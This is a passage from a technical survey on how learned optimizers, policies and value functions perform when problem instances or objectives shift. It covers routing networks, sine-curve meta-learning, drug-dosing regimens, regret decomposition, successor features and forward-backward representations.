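The two networks that did best on uniform cities did worst on clustered ones. POMO's poor score on uniform cities may partly reflect how Bae sampled its tours, since POMO's standard procedure came within 2.27% of LKH-3 on eight other uniform instances. The other two networks' sharp decline on clustered cities doesn't depend on POMO's score.

Bae also tested whether sampling more tours for some instances and fewer for others would make better use of a fixed sampling budget. The test set had 50 uniform and 50 clustered instances, with an average of 100 tours each. Reallocation cut the mean excess length by a relative 11.5% for the Attention Model and 12.0% for SymNCO, but did not help POMO (−0.3%). These figures don't count the samples that guided the allocation. When Bae counted 20 such tours per instance against the same budget, the reductions fell to 3.4%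 and 4.6%.

Bae's first version reported no detectable gain from reallocation on uniform cities alone. A correction in November 2026 replaced that finding with small gains of 1.1% to 1.6% for all three networks. The result on the mixed test set still held, with recomputed gains of 13.9% for the Attention Model and 12.0% for SymNCO.

Extra attempts help little when a network rarely proposes a good answer. In a follow-up, *Give Up to Get More* (2026), Bae studied rules that give harder inputs more attempts. The best such rule achieved at least half of the attainable gain on workloads that a model mostly solved, but at most 13% on workloads that it mostly failed.

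### Shifts that a network can follow

The same network can handle one shift in the problem instances and fail on another. In *Model of Models*, Howell (2026) trained a network that receives ten points from a sine curve and outputs the weights of a second, small network meant to reproduce the whole curve. The ten points are the problem instance, the weights are the candidate solution, and the objective is the squared error on other points of the curve. The training curves ranged in amplitude (height) from 0.1 to 5 but all had the same frequency.

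Howell compared this fully amortized network with MAML, a semi-amortized method that learns starting weights and then adjusts them by gradient descent on the ten points. The table gives mean squared errors, which roughly equal the gap because a perfect fit would have zero error.

| Test curves | Weight-emitting network | MAML, 5 gradient steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same range as training | 0.0003 | 0.125 |
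| Amplitude 5 to 6 | 0.0030 | 0.744 |
| Amplitude 6 to 7 | 0.0232 | 1.859 |
| Frequency 1.2 to 1.5 times higher | 3.80 | 1.78 |
| Frequency 1.5 to 2 times higher | 8.22 | 3.74 |

On taller curves, the weight-emitting network's error grew 77-fold but stayed small. MAML's errors were much larger, and with 20 gradient steps it diverged on the tallest curves because its fixed step size was too big for the larger errors. On faster curves, both methods failed. Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of about 4. On the fastest curves, the weight-emitting network did worse than this and MAML did barely better.

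The structure of the second network probably explains this. Making a curve taller only requires larger weights in the last layer, and the first network had already learned to vary height from the training curves. Making a curve oscillate faster requires a change in how the second network processes its input, which no training curve had required. Checking the range of the inputs could miss this failure, because the points on a faster curve can all lie within the range of heights seen in training.

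The weight-emitting network outperformed MAML on familiar curves partly because it was trained on about four times as many curves. When both were trained on the same number, it was still about 34 times more accurate on familiar curves. Howell also tried the approach on ARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver must infer a rule from example grids. The approach solved 11.5% of new puzzles built from familiar rules and none of the evaluation puzzles with unseen rules.

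In one drug-dosing study, a large shift did little harm. In *Bayesian optimization on amortized search space*, Fauvel, Pavone and colleagues (2026) trained a network to choose doses of levodopa-carbidopa, the most common treatment for Parkinson's disease, for simulated patients. The network takes fourteen parameters that describe how a patient absorbs and responds to the drug, and chooses the sizes and times of up to seven daily doses to keep the drug's concentration near the patient's target. On 500 new patients from the training population, its median error was 0.2163, compared with 0.2142 for an optimizer run separately for each patient. The network took 0.116 milliseconds per patient and the optimizer 11.7 seconds.

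Doctors do not know these parameters for a real patient, so the method searches for a good regimen by trial over 50 days. Each day, the patient receives the regimen that the network outputs for one set of parameter values. Bayesian optimization, a technique for choosing trials when each one takes substantial time or resources, then uses the patient's response to select the next set.

Fauvel and colleagues tested the method, without retraining the network, on patients whose drug absorption or sensitivity differed from the training population's average by 1.5 or 3 standard deviations. At 3 standard deviations, most patients had parameters outside the range that the search covered. Searching through the network still matched or beat the alternatives in almost every comparison. One variant did worse than a competing method in the high-sensitivity population at 3 standard deviations, where every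 simulated patient failed the researchers' criterion for being treatable.

The researchers' explanation is that many different patients need the same regimen. Patients differ in 14 parameters, but the network's regimens vary along only about three to five independent directions, so a patient with unfamiliar parameters can still need a familiar regimen. The researchers checked this on one random patient for each type of shift, and the best regimen the network could produce was indistinguishable from the one that direct optimization found.

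The robustness in this experiment is that of a combined system that uses feedback from the patient at run time. The experiment does not test the network's one-pass answer for shifted patients, because the method never gives the network their true parameters. In a separate test, Fauvel and colleagues changed the objective so that the best regimen lay at a random point among all admissible ones. The search through the network then settled on a worse regimen than searches over the full set did.

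### Predicting the shifted gap

These cases differ mainly in whether the new instances need solutions like those the network learned to produce in training. The shifted patients needed familiar regimens, and the taller sine curves needed a modest extension of a familiar change, but the faster curves and the unseen mixtures needed outputs unlike any in training.

A planner can still perform poorly when it is able to produce the right solution. A routing network can output any ordering of the cities, including the best one, but on clustered maps it has learned to give short tours low probability. A hundred samples covered almost none of the possible tours, although fifty trials were enough to search a few dimensions of drug regimens.

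Using the objective at run time helps in only some of these cases. The iterative solver handled unseen mixtures when it had the right dictionary. MAML also used run-time data, but its starting weights and step size came from training, and it did worse than the fully amortized network on taller curves.

The gap on familiar instances is a poor guide to the gap on shifted ones. Averaging over $p(x)$ tests a network only where $p(x)$ has weight, and two networks can agree on every training instance while differing arbitrarily elsewhere. Howell's network had an error of 0.0003 on familiar curves, 0.0232 under one shift and 8.22 under another, so no rule based only on the error on familiar curves could have predicted both shifted errors. Bae's results show that ranking networks from smallest to largest training gap can put the most fragile ones first, but they cover only three networks and don't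 show that a smaller training gap makes a network more fragile.

Measuring the gap directly on a sample of the new instances is more reliable, and it is possible because the objective has not changed. Direct tests are also needed for unusual chess positions and for learned update rules on new tasks. The network's output may give little warning, as Howell's network produced wrong curves with no sign of uncertainty. Bae's 20-tour probe is a partial exception. It identified instances that deserved more attempts from the spread of tour lengths on each map, without a reference solution or a label for the type of map.

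## What a new objective does, depending on where the objective enters

A new objective can change the best solution to a familiar problem. For example, the operators of a humanoid trained to run may want it to stand still instead. The system's response depends on how it receives the new objective.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, training fixes the objective in the network's weights, as in an ordinary policy network.

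The network can instead take a description $w$ of the objective as an input, together with the instance $x$, and train on many values of $w$. Howell trained such policies for a simulated two-legged runner, with a different target speed for each task. The network inferred the target speed from one episode and used it to control the runner in the next.

A system can also consult the objective while it solves the problem, as semi-amortized models and planners do.

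A new objective shifts the system's inputs only if the system takes the objective as an input, $w$. The problem instance is then the pair $(x, w)$, and the new objective is an unfamiliar value of $w$. The smoothness bound for instance shifts applies, with $d$ now including the distance between objectives. If training has fixed the objective in the weights, changing the objective doesn't change the output for a given $x$. If the system evaluates the objective at run time, the change affects the scores or gradients it computes.

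Many systems combine these designs. A robot's planner might use a new reward to score the next second of movement but rely on a value function trained on the old reward for everything after that. *Retargetability* is how competent a planner becomes at a new objective when given that objective without retraining. A policy with its objective fixed in the weights has no retargetability because it has no input for a new objective.

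### Splitting the regret

Suppose a network trained on $f$ now has to solve problems scored by $g$. Let $\hat y$ be its output, $y^\star_f$ the best solution under $f$, and $y^\star_g$ the best under $g$. Adding and subtracting $g(y^\star_f)$ splits the regret in two:

$$g(\hat y) - g(y^\star_g) = \underbrace{g(\hat y) - g(y^\star_f)}_{\text{training term}} + \underbrace{g(y^\star_f) - g(y^\star_g)}_{\text{mismatch term}}.$$

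The training term compares the network with a perfect network for $f$. If $g$ is continuous, this term approaches zero as training brings $\hat y$ closer to $y^\star_f$. It can be negative, since the network's error may happen to improve $g$.

The mismatch term is the regret under $g$ of a network that optimizes $f$ perfectly. It is never negative, and further training on $f$ cannot reduce it, because it does not depend on $\hat y$. If $f$ has several equally good solutions, the mismatch depends on which one the network learned, and $f$ does not favor the one that is best under $g$.

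The mismatch is small when the two objectives nearly agree. If they differ by at most $\epsilon$ on every solution, then

$$g(y^\star_f) \le f(y^\star_f) + \epsilon \le f(y^\star_g) + \epsilon \le g(y^\star_g) + 2\epsilon,$$

so the mismatch is at most $2\epsilon$. Small differences can add up over a long task, though. If two rewards differ by at most 0.01 per step, their totals over 100 steps can differ by 1, and the bound on the mismatch is 2.

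### An objective fixed in the weights

Let the old objective be $f(y; x) = (y - x)^2$ and the new one $g(y; x) = (y + x)^2$. The best solution changes from $x$ to $-x$. For $x = 2$, suppose the trained network outputs 1.9.

Under $f$ the gap is $(1.9 - 2)^2 = 0.01$. Under $g$ the best solution is $-2$, where $g$ is zero, and the network's regret is $(1.9 + 2)^2 = 15.21$. A perfect network for $f$ would output 2 and have a regret of 16 under $g$. The mismatch term is therefore 16 and the training term is $-0.79$, so better training on $f$ would slightly increase the regret under $g$.

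Better training can also reduce regret under a new objective. If the new objective were $(y - 3x)^2$, with its best solution at 6, improving the output from 1.9 to 2 would lower the regret from 16.81 to 16. In both cases, most of the regret comes from the mismatch between the objectives. The original gap matters more when the objectives are close. Under $(y - 1.1x)^2$, the best solution is 2.2, the network's regret is 0.09 and a perfectly trained network's is 0.04, so imperfect training accounts for more than half of the regret.

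Anyone who monitors this network with $f$ will find nothing wrong, because the gap is still 0.01. Scoring the output with $g$ shows the problem but does not fix it, and running the network again gives the same 1.9.

A network that is accurate for one objective can do worse on another than a constant output would. Howell took small networks that the weight-emitting network had produced for particular sine curves and ran them on other curves. The mean squared error rose from 0.0003 to 5.96, which is worse than outputting zero everywhere.

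Training on several objectives does not solve the problem if the network cannot tell which one applies. In the toy example, a network trained equally often on $f$ and $g$, with only $x$ as input, would do best on average by outputting 0, for a regret of 4 under each. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in policies. A policy that receives no information about the current reward and dynamics learns an average behavior that is generally not optimal for any one task.

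Their experiment on a simulated humanoid shows how much this averaging can matter, although it varied the dynamics, not the reward. The humanoid had to reproduce recorded human motions. A version trained under varied wind and gravity had a joint-position error of 132.7, compared with 117.2 for one trained without the variation. Supplying a learned estimate of the current conditions lowered the error to 121.5.

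### An objective consulted at run time

Now let the system use the same output, 1.9, as a starting point for gradient descent on $g$. The gradient is $2(y + 2)$, so with a step size of 0.25 each update is

$$y \leftarrow y - 0.25 \cdot 2(y + 2) = y - \tfrac{1}{2}(y + 2).$$

Each step halves the distance to $-2$ and so divides the regret by four.

| Gradient steps | Solution | Regret under $g$ |
|---|---|---|
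| 0 | 1.900 | 15.21 |
| 1 | −0.050 | 3.80 |
| 2 | −1.025 | 0.95 |
| 3 | −1.513 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −1.756 | 0.06 |
| 5 | −1.878 | 0.015 |

Training on $f$ contributes only the starting point, which is a poor one in this case. Reaching any given regret takes exactly one more step from a perfect solution to $f$ than from zero. The difference is small because the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the starting regret.

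Marino, Piché and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization*, attribute the difference between the two designs to when each network gets gradients from the objective. A direct policy network gets them only after it has produced its output, and uses them only for training. Their iterative network gets them while it is still adjusting its output. They argue that only the iterative network can generalize to new objectives, and they tested this on a simulated robot.

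Access to the new objective doesn't guarantee recovery, because a step size tuned to one objective can be far too large for another. If the new objective were $5(y + 2)^2$, the best solution would still be $-2$, but with the same step size each update would multiply the error by $-1.5$, and after five steps the regret would be over 4,000. Howell's fixed-step version of MAML diverged on tall sine curves for a similar reason.

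The starting point also matters more when $g$ has several local optima, because gradient descent tends to settle in one near where it started. More computation helps a planner that draws its candidates from a learned proposal, but how much it needs depends on the old objective, $f$. If training on $f$ has reduced the probability of the best action under $g$ to one in a thousand, 100 samples will include that action only about 10% of the time. Reaching 95% takes about 3,000 samples.

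### An objective supplied as an input

As an example of the input design, suppose the objective is $(y - w^2)^2$, where $y$ is the model's output and $w$ identifies the objective. The best solution is $w^2$. If the model can only learn a straight line and training covers $w$ evenly from 0 to 1, the best fit is $w - \tfrac{1}{6}$, with a mean gap of $\tfrac{1}{180}$, or about 0.0056. At $w = 3$, the model outputs 2.83 while the best solution is 9, so its regret is about 38.

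Training on more objectives can help, and so can a model whose form suits the solution map:

| Model | Training range of $w$ | Mean gap in training | Regret at $w = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0 to 1 | 0.0056 | 38.0 |
| Straight line | 0 to 2 | 0.089 | 13.4 |
| Straight line | 0 to 3 | 0.45 | 2.25 |
| Exact curve, then its tangent | 0 to 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Quadratic | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

Widening the range of objectives without increasing the model's capacity raises the mean gap on the original objectives. For a range from 0 to $W$, the best line is $Ww - W^2/6$, and its mean gap over that range is $W^4/180$. Tripling the range cuts the regret at $w = 3$ from 38 to 2.25 but raises the mean gap on the original objectives, those with $w$ between 0 and 1, from 0.0056 to 0.45.

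The network in the fourth row, like the one in the earlier $y = x^2$ example, is exact within the training range and continues in a straight line outside it. Real networks behave similarly. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied ReLU networks, whose units output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. Outside the training range, the networks' predictions became almost exactly linear along any direction from the origin, often very close to the training data, and straight lines explained more than 99% of the variation. The paper also proves the effect for very wide two-layer networks under idealized training.

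ReLU networks therefore extrapolate most nonlinear functions badly, including quadratics. When Xu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with units that square their input, a two-layer network extrapolated a quadratic well, but a four-layer network did not, because stacking the units produces polynomials of higher degree. The architecture has to match the particular solution map, which an engineer may not know in advance.

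*Exactness at Inference* (2026) warns against extending the ReLU result to other units by intuition. The measured network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit flattens toward zero on one side and becomes linear on the other.

Even when the solution map is linear, a network needs the right training data to learn it. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealized networks learn a linear map everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some directions were missing. Suppose $w$ contains one weight for a robot's speed and one for its energy use, and both were positive throughout training. Making one negative points $w$ in a direction that no training objective covered, however many positive combinations the training included.

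Some systems train on a very broad family of objectives without anyone having to write them down. Behavior foundation models learn features $\varphi(s)$ of the states in one environment and represent a reward as a weighted sum of them:

$$r(s) \approx \varphi(s)^\top z.$$

The policy takes the weights $z$ as an input and trains on many values of $z$. When a user labels some states with their values under a new reward, linear regression finds the matching $z$. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), if training succeeds, the policy is approximately optimal for every reward that the features can express, and adding features lets them express more rewards. In experiments by Touati and colleagues on unseen tasks, such policies performed about 80% as well as leading methods trained to convergence on each task.

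The policy receives only the part of a reward that a weighted sum of the features can express. If the features miss part of the reward, even a perfect policy for $z$ will not fully match the real objective. Performance also depends on how the system infers $z$ from the reward. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) changed this inference step and improved performance on 18 of 20 tasks in one benchmark and 42 of 45 in another, all with rewards that give frequent feedback. When a policy seems not to follow a new objective, the cause is therefore sometimes that $z$ describes the objective poorly.

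The same is true when examples specify the objective. Given one point from a sine curve, Howell's network, which outputs weights, had an error of 1.84. The error fell to 0.31 with two points, 0.06 with three and 0.0003 with ten. The curves have two unknowns, height and horizontal offset, so one point cannot identify the curve however good the network is.

Grigsby and colleagues compared supervised training on known rewards with a behavior foundation model. The test environment was a grid of 81 colored cells, each with its own reward, where the agent had to find the best cell and stay there. They rearranged the cells to create new environments and redrew the rewards to create new objectives. The agent had six episodes to adapt to each task, so the objective entered through the rewards it had already received.

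Agents with supervised training got better at unseen tasks as the number of training rewards and environments grew, but they needed a diverse mixture of both to close the gap between training and test tasks. The behavior foundation model adapted to unseen rewards in a single environment without using any reward labels in training. It failed with several training environments because it could not identify which arrangement of cells it was in. Grigsby and colleagues then combined the two approaches in a hybrid that could match supervised training on rewards in the training set and also generalize to rewards outside it.

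### One task in all three designs

Statistical inference allows a direct comparison of the designs. A scientist often has a simulator that turns parameters into data and wants to infer the parameters from the data. The answer is a posterior, which depends on the data and the *prior*, the distribution of plausible parameters before seeing the data. The ELBO contains the prior, so changing the prior changes the objective and therefore the best answer for the same data.

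Suppose two hypotheses start out equally likely, and data raise the probability of the first to 80%. If a scientist later decides that the first hypothesis had only a 10% chance to begin with, its correct probability given the same data is about 31%. Zang, Lin and Liu (2026) point out in *Guidance for Prior Change via Density Ratio Estimation* that a network trained on the old prior continues to reflect it, so here it would still output 80%.

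Yang, Rissanen and colleagues (2025), in *PriorGuide*, tested three methods that correspond to the three designs. Simformer has the prior fixed in its weights. ACE takes the prior as an input, in the form of a separate histogram for each parameter. PriorGuide starts from a trained Simformer and consults the new prior while generating an answer, using the relation

$$q(\theta \mid x) \propto \frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\; p(\theta \mid x),$$

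where $p(\theta)$ is the old prior over parameters $\theta$, $q(\theta)$ is the new one, and $x$ is the data. Simformer is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a sample through many small steps. At each step PriorGuide adds a correction based on the ratio $q(\theta)/p(\theta)$.

The table gives results for narrow new priors, which change the answer substantially. The score is a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing the method's samples from correct ones. A score of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is always right.

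| Problem | Simformer (fixed) | ACE (input) | PriorGuide (consulted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moons, a two-parameter test | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Ornstein–Uhlenbeck random process | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Turin radio propagation model | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Linear model, 10 parameters | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Linear model, 20 parameters | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Model of human perception | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

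Consulting the new prior worked best on all six problems, and ACE beat Simformer on five. The ranking is less clear by other measures. On the 20-parameter linear model, PriorGuide's samples had an average error of 0.28 against the true parameters, close to Simformer's 0.30, while ACE's had 0.10. PriorGuide also had the worst classifier score on the perception model when the new prior was mildly informative.

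ACE did worse with priors that had two peaks. On the 10-parameter linear model, its score rose from 0.78 to 0.96 (higher is worse), while PriorGuide's rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. This is probably because separate histograms cannot represent which values of different parameters belong together, so ACE never received the full objective.

PriorGuide's accuracy generally improved with more computation, and the best results came from 25 to 50 diffusion steps with extra corrective steps after each one. But PriorGuide needs a new prior that overlaps the old one. Where the old prior $p(\theta)$ is close to zero, the ratio of the new prior to the old becomes very large, and the underlying network has had almost no training examples.

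In Zang and colleagues' tests with poor overlap, PriorGuide scored about 0.69 on a six-parameter linear model and about 0.65 on the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process. Their own method, which trains a small network to estimate the correction, scored about 0.58 and 0.54 on the same problems, but it still failed on Two Moons when the overlap was poor. Both methods fit a small model for each new prior, so neither relies purely on run-time computation.

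Errors can also build up when the objective changes repeatedly. Zang and colleagues estimated the properties of a planet from a series of dips in its star's brightness, using each posterior as the prior for the next observation. PriorGuide became unstable after a few updates, with posteriors that were far too wide or had collapsed. The estimates from their own method moved steadily toward the accepted values.

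### What each design predicts

When training has fixed the objective in the weights, the system should keep pursuing the old objective competently, scoring well under $f$ while its regret under $g$ stays near the mismatch term. Testing this requires scores under both objectives, because a system that breaks on unfamiliar inputs should do badly under both. The predicted pattern resembles *goal misgeneralization*, in which a trained system competently pursues a goal that its designers did not intend.

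If the objective is an input, regret should be low for objectives similar to those in training and rise as they become less similar. Similarity here depends on what the new solutions require as well as on the numbers that describe the objective. A quadratic model in the toy example has no regret at any $w$, and a behavior foundation model can fail on a simple reward that its features cannot express.

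A system that uses the objective during search should have lower regret under $g$ as it takes more steps or examines more candidates. If the regret levels off well above zero, the search may have reached a local optimum, or some learned part of the system may still reflect the old objective.

The original gap is most informative about the first prediction. In the toy example, a gap of 0.01 under $f$ means that the output lies between 1.9 and 2.1, so the regret under $g$ must be between 15.21 and 16.81. But calculating that regret requires the formula for $g$, and the gap would still be 0.01 if $g$ were nearly identical to $f$. By itself, the gap indicates how well the network will pursue $f$ on familiar instances. It also gives no information about anything that $f$ ignores. If $f$ scores only a robot's speed and $g$ also penalizes noise, a robot with a zero gap under $f$ could be quiet or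 very loud.

As with instance shifts, one cannot predict from the original gap how fast performance decays with distance. Two of the toy models in the table have a mean gap of zero, but their regrets at $w = 3$ are 16 and 0. The straight line with the largest gap has a regret of only 2.25.

The gap also isn't a good measure of recovery. Moving the starting point from 1.9 to 2, which closes the gap under $f$, changes the regret after five steps on $g$ only from 0.0149 to 0.0156. Recovery speed depends on the shape of $g$ and the step size, which the gap under $f$ doesn't measure.

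## Value functions when the reward changes

A value function amortizes the work of following a policy forward from a state and adding up the rewards. A planner can look up the stored total instead of simulating the future, but the total is generally wrong once the reward changes. How much of the earlier work can be reused depends on whether the system stored only the total or also the predictions used to compute it.

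### What the stored number combines

Value networks usually learn from the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that follow it:

$$V^\pi(x) = \sum_u \pi(u \mid x)\Big[r(x,u) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u)\,V^\pi(x')\Big].$$

Here $P$ is the environment's dynamics, the probability that action $u$ in state $x$ leads to state $x'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

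For a finite number of states, let $r$ list the expected reward in each state and let $T$ hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly gives an expansion that *Reward Bases* (2024) uses:

$$V = r + \gamma T r + \gamma^2 T^2 r + \cdots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots)\,r.$$

A value function $V$ does not determine the reward and transition matrix that produced it. For any other transition matrix $T'$, whether from different dynamics or a different policy, the reward $r' = (I - \gamma T')V$ produces exactly the same values. Storing action values instead shows which action the agent ranks highest, but not the outcomes behind the ranking.

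Suppose an agent first chooses Left or Right. Right leads to C, and Left leads to a choice between A and B. A is worth 10, B 0 and C 5, with no discounting. The best policy goes left and picks A, so the stored value of Left is 10. But Left would also be worth 10 if A were worth 20 and the policy picked A only half the time.

Now suppose the rewards change to 0 for A and 10 for B, while C stays at 5. Left is worth 0 under the original policy and 5 under the policy that picks A half the time. The stored value of Left was 10 under both policies, so it isn't enough to work out the new one.

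An agent that keeps using its old action values goes left, picks A and gets nothing, although a reward of 10 was available. Further training would fix this slowly, because each update passes information back by only one step. Visiting A lowers the value of picking A, but the value of Left changes only when the agent goes left again.

### Giving the value function a goal

One remedy is to make the goal an input to the value function. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained a network $V(x, g)$ to estimate the value of state $x$ when the goal is $g$. In their main design, one network turns the state into a short list of numbers, another does the same for the goal, and the dot product of the two lists is the value. They arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, factored the table into one list per state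 and one per goal, and trained the two networks to output these lists. This was about ten times faster than training both networks together directly on the values.

Scores for the resulting policies range from 0 for random behavior to 1 for optimal behavior. In a small grid world with deadly lava squares, training on a random half of the possible goals gave useful policies for the other half. A four-room maze was harder. When all the training goals were in three of the rooms, policies for goals in the fourth scored only 0.24, with a spread of 0.08. Training had already included states in the fourth room, and the network shared features between states and goals, so the room itself was not new to it.

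Schaul and colleagues also found that very short lists were enough for near-optimal behavior, although longer lists kept making the values more accurate. A value function can have sizable errors and still rank the actions correctly, so its prediction error is a poor measure of the regret from acting on it.

A universal value function still returns one number that combines reward, dynamics and policy. Its flexibility comes from training on many goals, and its input must be able to describe the new goal. A network trained only to reach single locations cannot take "reach this place but stay out of that one" as input.

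### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, separated the reward from the prediction. Like behavior foundation models, their method writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi^\top w$. The weights $w$ do not depend on time, so they can be moved outside the sum of future rewards:

$$Q^\pi(x,u) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t \phi_t^\top w\Big] = \psi^\pi(x,u)^\top w.$$

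The *successor features* $\psi^\pi$ are the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes action $u$ and then follows policy $\pi$. They obey a Bellman equation with features in place of rewards, so standard reinforcement learning methods can learn them. When the reward changes, the system only needs the new $w$, and the dot product of $\psi^\pi$ and $w$ gives the new value. Barreto and colleagues compare this to a factory whose production line is stable while the prices of its goods, which correspond to $w$, vary.

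In the example, let the three features record arrival at A, B and C. The weights change from $(10, 0, 5)$ to $(0, 10, 5)$.

| Action | Successor features (A, B, C) | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| Right | (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| A, after Left | (1, 0, 0) | 10 | 0 |
| B, after Left | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 10 |

Every new value is correct for the old policy. The agent compares 0 for Left with 5 for Right, goes right, and misses the 10 at B. The bottom row gives B's new value correctly, but the entry for Left assumes that the agent will still pick A afterwards. Separating out the reward does not remove the old policy from $\psi$. The older *successor representation*, which has one feature per state, also keeps the old policy after the reward is separated out. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017)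 defines it as the time an agent can expect to spend in each state under a particular policy.

Successor features still halve the regret, from 10 to 5. To remove the rest, the agent could learn the successor features of its improved policy, which goes right but would pick B if it went left. The entry for Left becomes $(0, 1, 0)$ and its value becomes 10, so the agent then chooses Left. Each round of relearning needs new experience or a model of the environment, and a reward that requires changing a longer sequence of choices can take more rounds.

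### Choosing among several stored policies

An agent that has solved several tasks can keep the successor features of every policy it learned. *Generalized policy improvement*, which Barreto and colleagues introduced in the same paper, evaluates all of them under the new reward and picks the action with the highest value under any of them:

$$\pi(x) \in \arg\max_u \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(x,u)^\top w.$$

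Suppose the agent had also learned a policy for an earlier task with weights $(0, 8, 5)$. That policy goes left and picks B, so its successor features for Left are $(0, 1, 0)$. Under the new reward, these features give Left a value of 10, and the agent collects all 10.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, from every state, apart from a penalty for errors in the value estimates. It can be better than all of them because it can use one policy's estimate in one state and another's in the next. They also bound its regret on a new task $w$ by the distance to the nearest task $w_j$ that the agent has solved:

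$$Q^*(x,u) - Q^\pi(x,u) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \|w - w_j\| + \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature list and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the value estimates.

The bound is loose in the example. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and exact values, having the policy for $(0, 8, 5)$ gives a bound of 40, but the actual loss is zero and no policy can lose more than 10 in this task. With only the original policy, the bound is about 283 and the loss is 4, since B's reward arrives one step later than C's and therefore counts as 9. The formula is more useful for deciding which policies to keep. Barreto and colleagues suggest storing a new policy only when its task is far enough from the tasks of policies already in the library.

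One test of successor features with generalized policy improvement used a four-room environment where an agent had to reach a goal while picking up good objects and avoiding bad ones. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and had different rewards for the three classes of objects. The method's average return was more than twice that of an earlier policy-reuse method, whose return was about twice that of ordinary Q-learning.

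Training a simulated robot arm on four target positions also improved its performance on eight others. However, the features were the distances to all 12 targets, so they could already express the test rewards. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extended the guarantees to rewards that the features cannot express exactly. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) combined the approach with universal value functions so that one network could generalize across task descriptions.

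### Forward-backward representations

The methods so far need a library of policies for particular tasks. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, instead train without any rewards. Their system is a behavior foundation model, with a policy $\pi_z$ for every list of numbers $z$. Let $M^{\pi_z}$ be the expected discounted number of future visits to each state and action under $\pi_z$. They train two networks, $F$ and $B$, so that

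$$M^{\pi_z}(x_0,u_0;\,x,u) \approx F(x_0,u_0,z)^\top B(x,u)\,\rho(x,u), \qquad \pi_z(x) = \arg\max_u F(x,u,z)^\top z.$$

$F$ describes where an action leads, $B$ describes how to reach a state, and $\rho$ is the distribution of states and actions in the training data. When a reward arrives, the system averages it against $B$ to get

$$z_r = \mathbb{E}_{\rho}[\,r(x,u)\,B(x,u)\,].$$

The policy $\pi_{z_r}$ is optimal if training was perfect. Summing the predicted visits, weighted by reward, gives the action value of any policy $\pi_z$ as $F(x,u,z)^\top z_r$. When $z = z_r$, this is $F(x,u,z_r)^\top z_r$, the quantity that $\pi_{z_r}$ maximizes. The policy therefore always takes the best action according to its own value function, so it is optimal by the Bellman equation.

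This solves the Left–Right problem. $F$ takes $z$ as an input, so its prediction for Left changes with the reward. For the new reward, it predicts arrival at B because the new policy picks B, regardless of what the old policy picked.

As in other behavior foundation models, the policy ignores part of some rewards, here any part uncorrelated with $B$. Touati and Ollivier also observed that the policies handled distant goals well but blurred local detail in the reward. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least one dimension for each combination of state and action. A 100-by-100 grid with four moves would need at least 40,000. With continuous states the number is infinite, and a larger network does not help. Any smaller representation gives arbitrarily wrong optimal values for some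 rewards.

Training is also difficult because $F$ must predict the results of policies that $F$ itself defines. Zheng and colleagues tested this in an environment with only three states and three actions. After 100,000 training steps, the predictions of future visits still had an error of about 0.04, and the values did not scale correctly when the reward was rescaled.

Zheng and colleagues' alternative, one-step FB, learns future visits only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward. In the three-state environment, its errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 steps, though it was solving an easier problem. Its values also depend on the policy that collected the data. If that policy picked A more often than B, one-step FB would value Left at less than 5 and go right. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may be suboptimal when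 a task needs several rounds of improvement.

Nevertheless, one-step FB scored higher than the original method in eight of ten groups of benchmark tasks, although some differences were smaller than the variation between runs. On tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, it averaged 645, compared with 246 for the original method. On these benchmarks, errors from unstable training apparently lowered scores more than stopping after one round of improvement did.

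### Results on unseen rewards

How well current methods work varies greatly with the task and training data. The figure given earlier, about 80% of the performance of task-specific training, came from standard simulated control tasks with large, varied datasets. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods and tested them on OGBench, a benchmark in which simulated robots must reach goals in mazes or move objects. No method averaged above 34% success in any of the six groups of tasks. On the two groups that used camera images, the best averages were 14% and 16%.

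Reported success rates also vary between papers. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, forward-backward representations succeeded on 25% of attempts in a large OGBench maze. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* reports 52.4% in what appears to be the same maze with the same type of data. Zheng and colleagues say they reimplemented every method because earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on these benchmarks.

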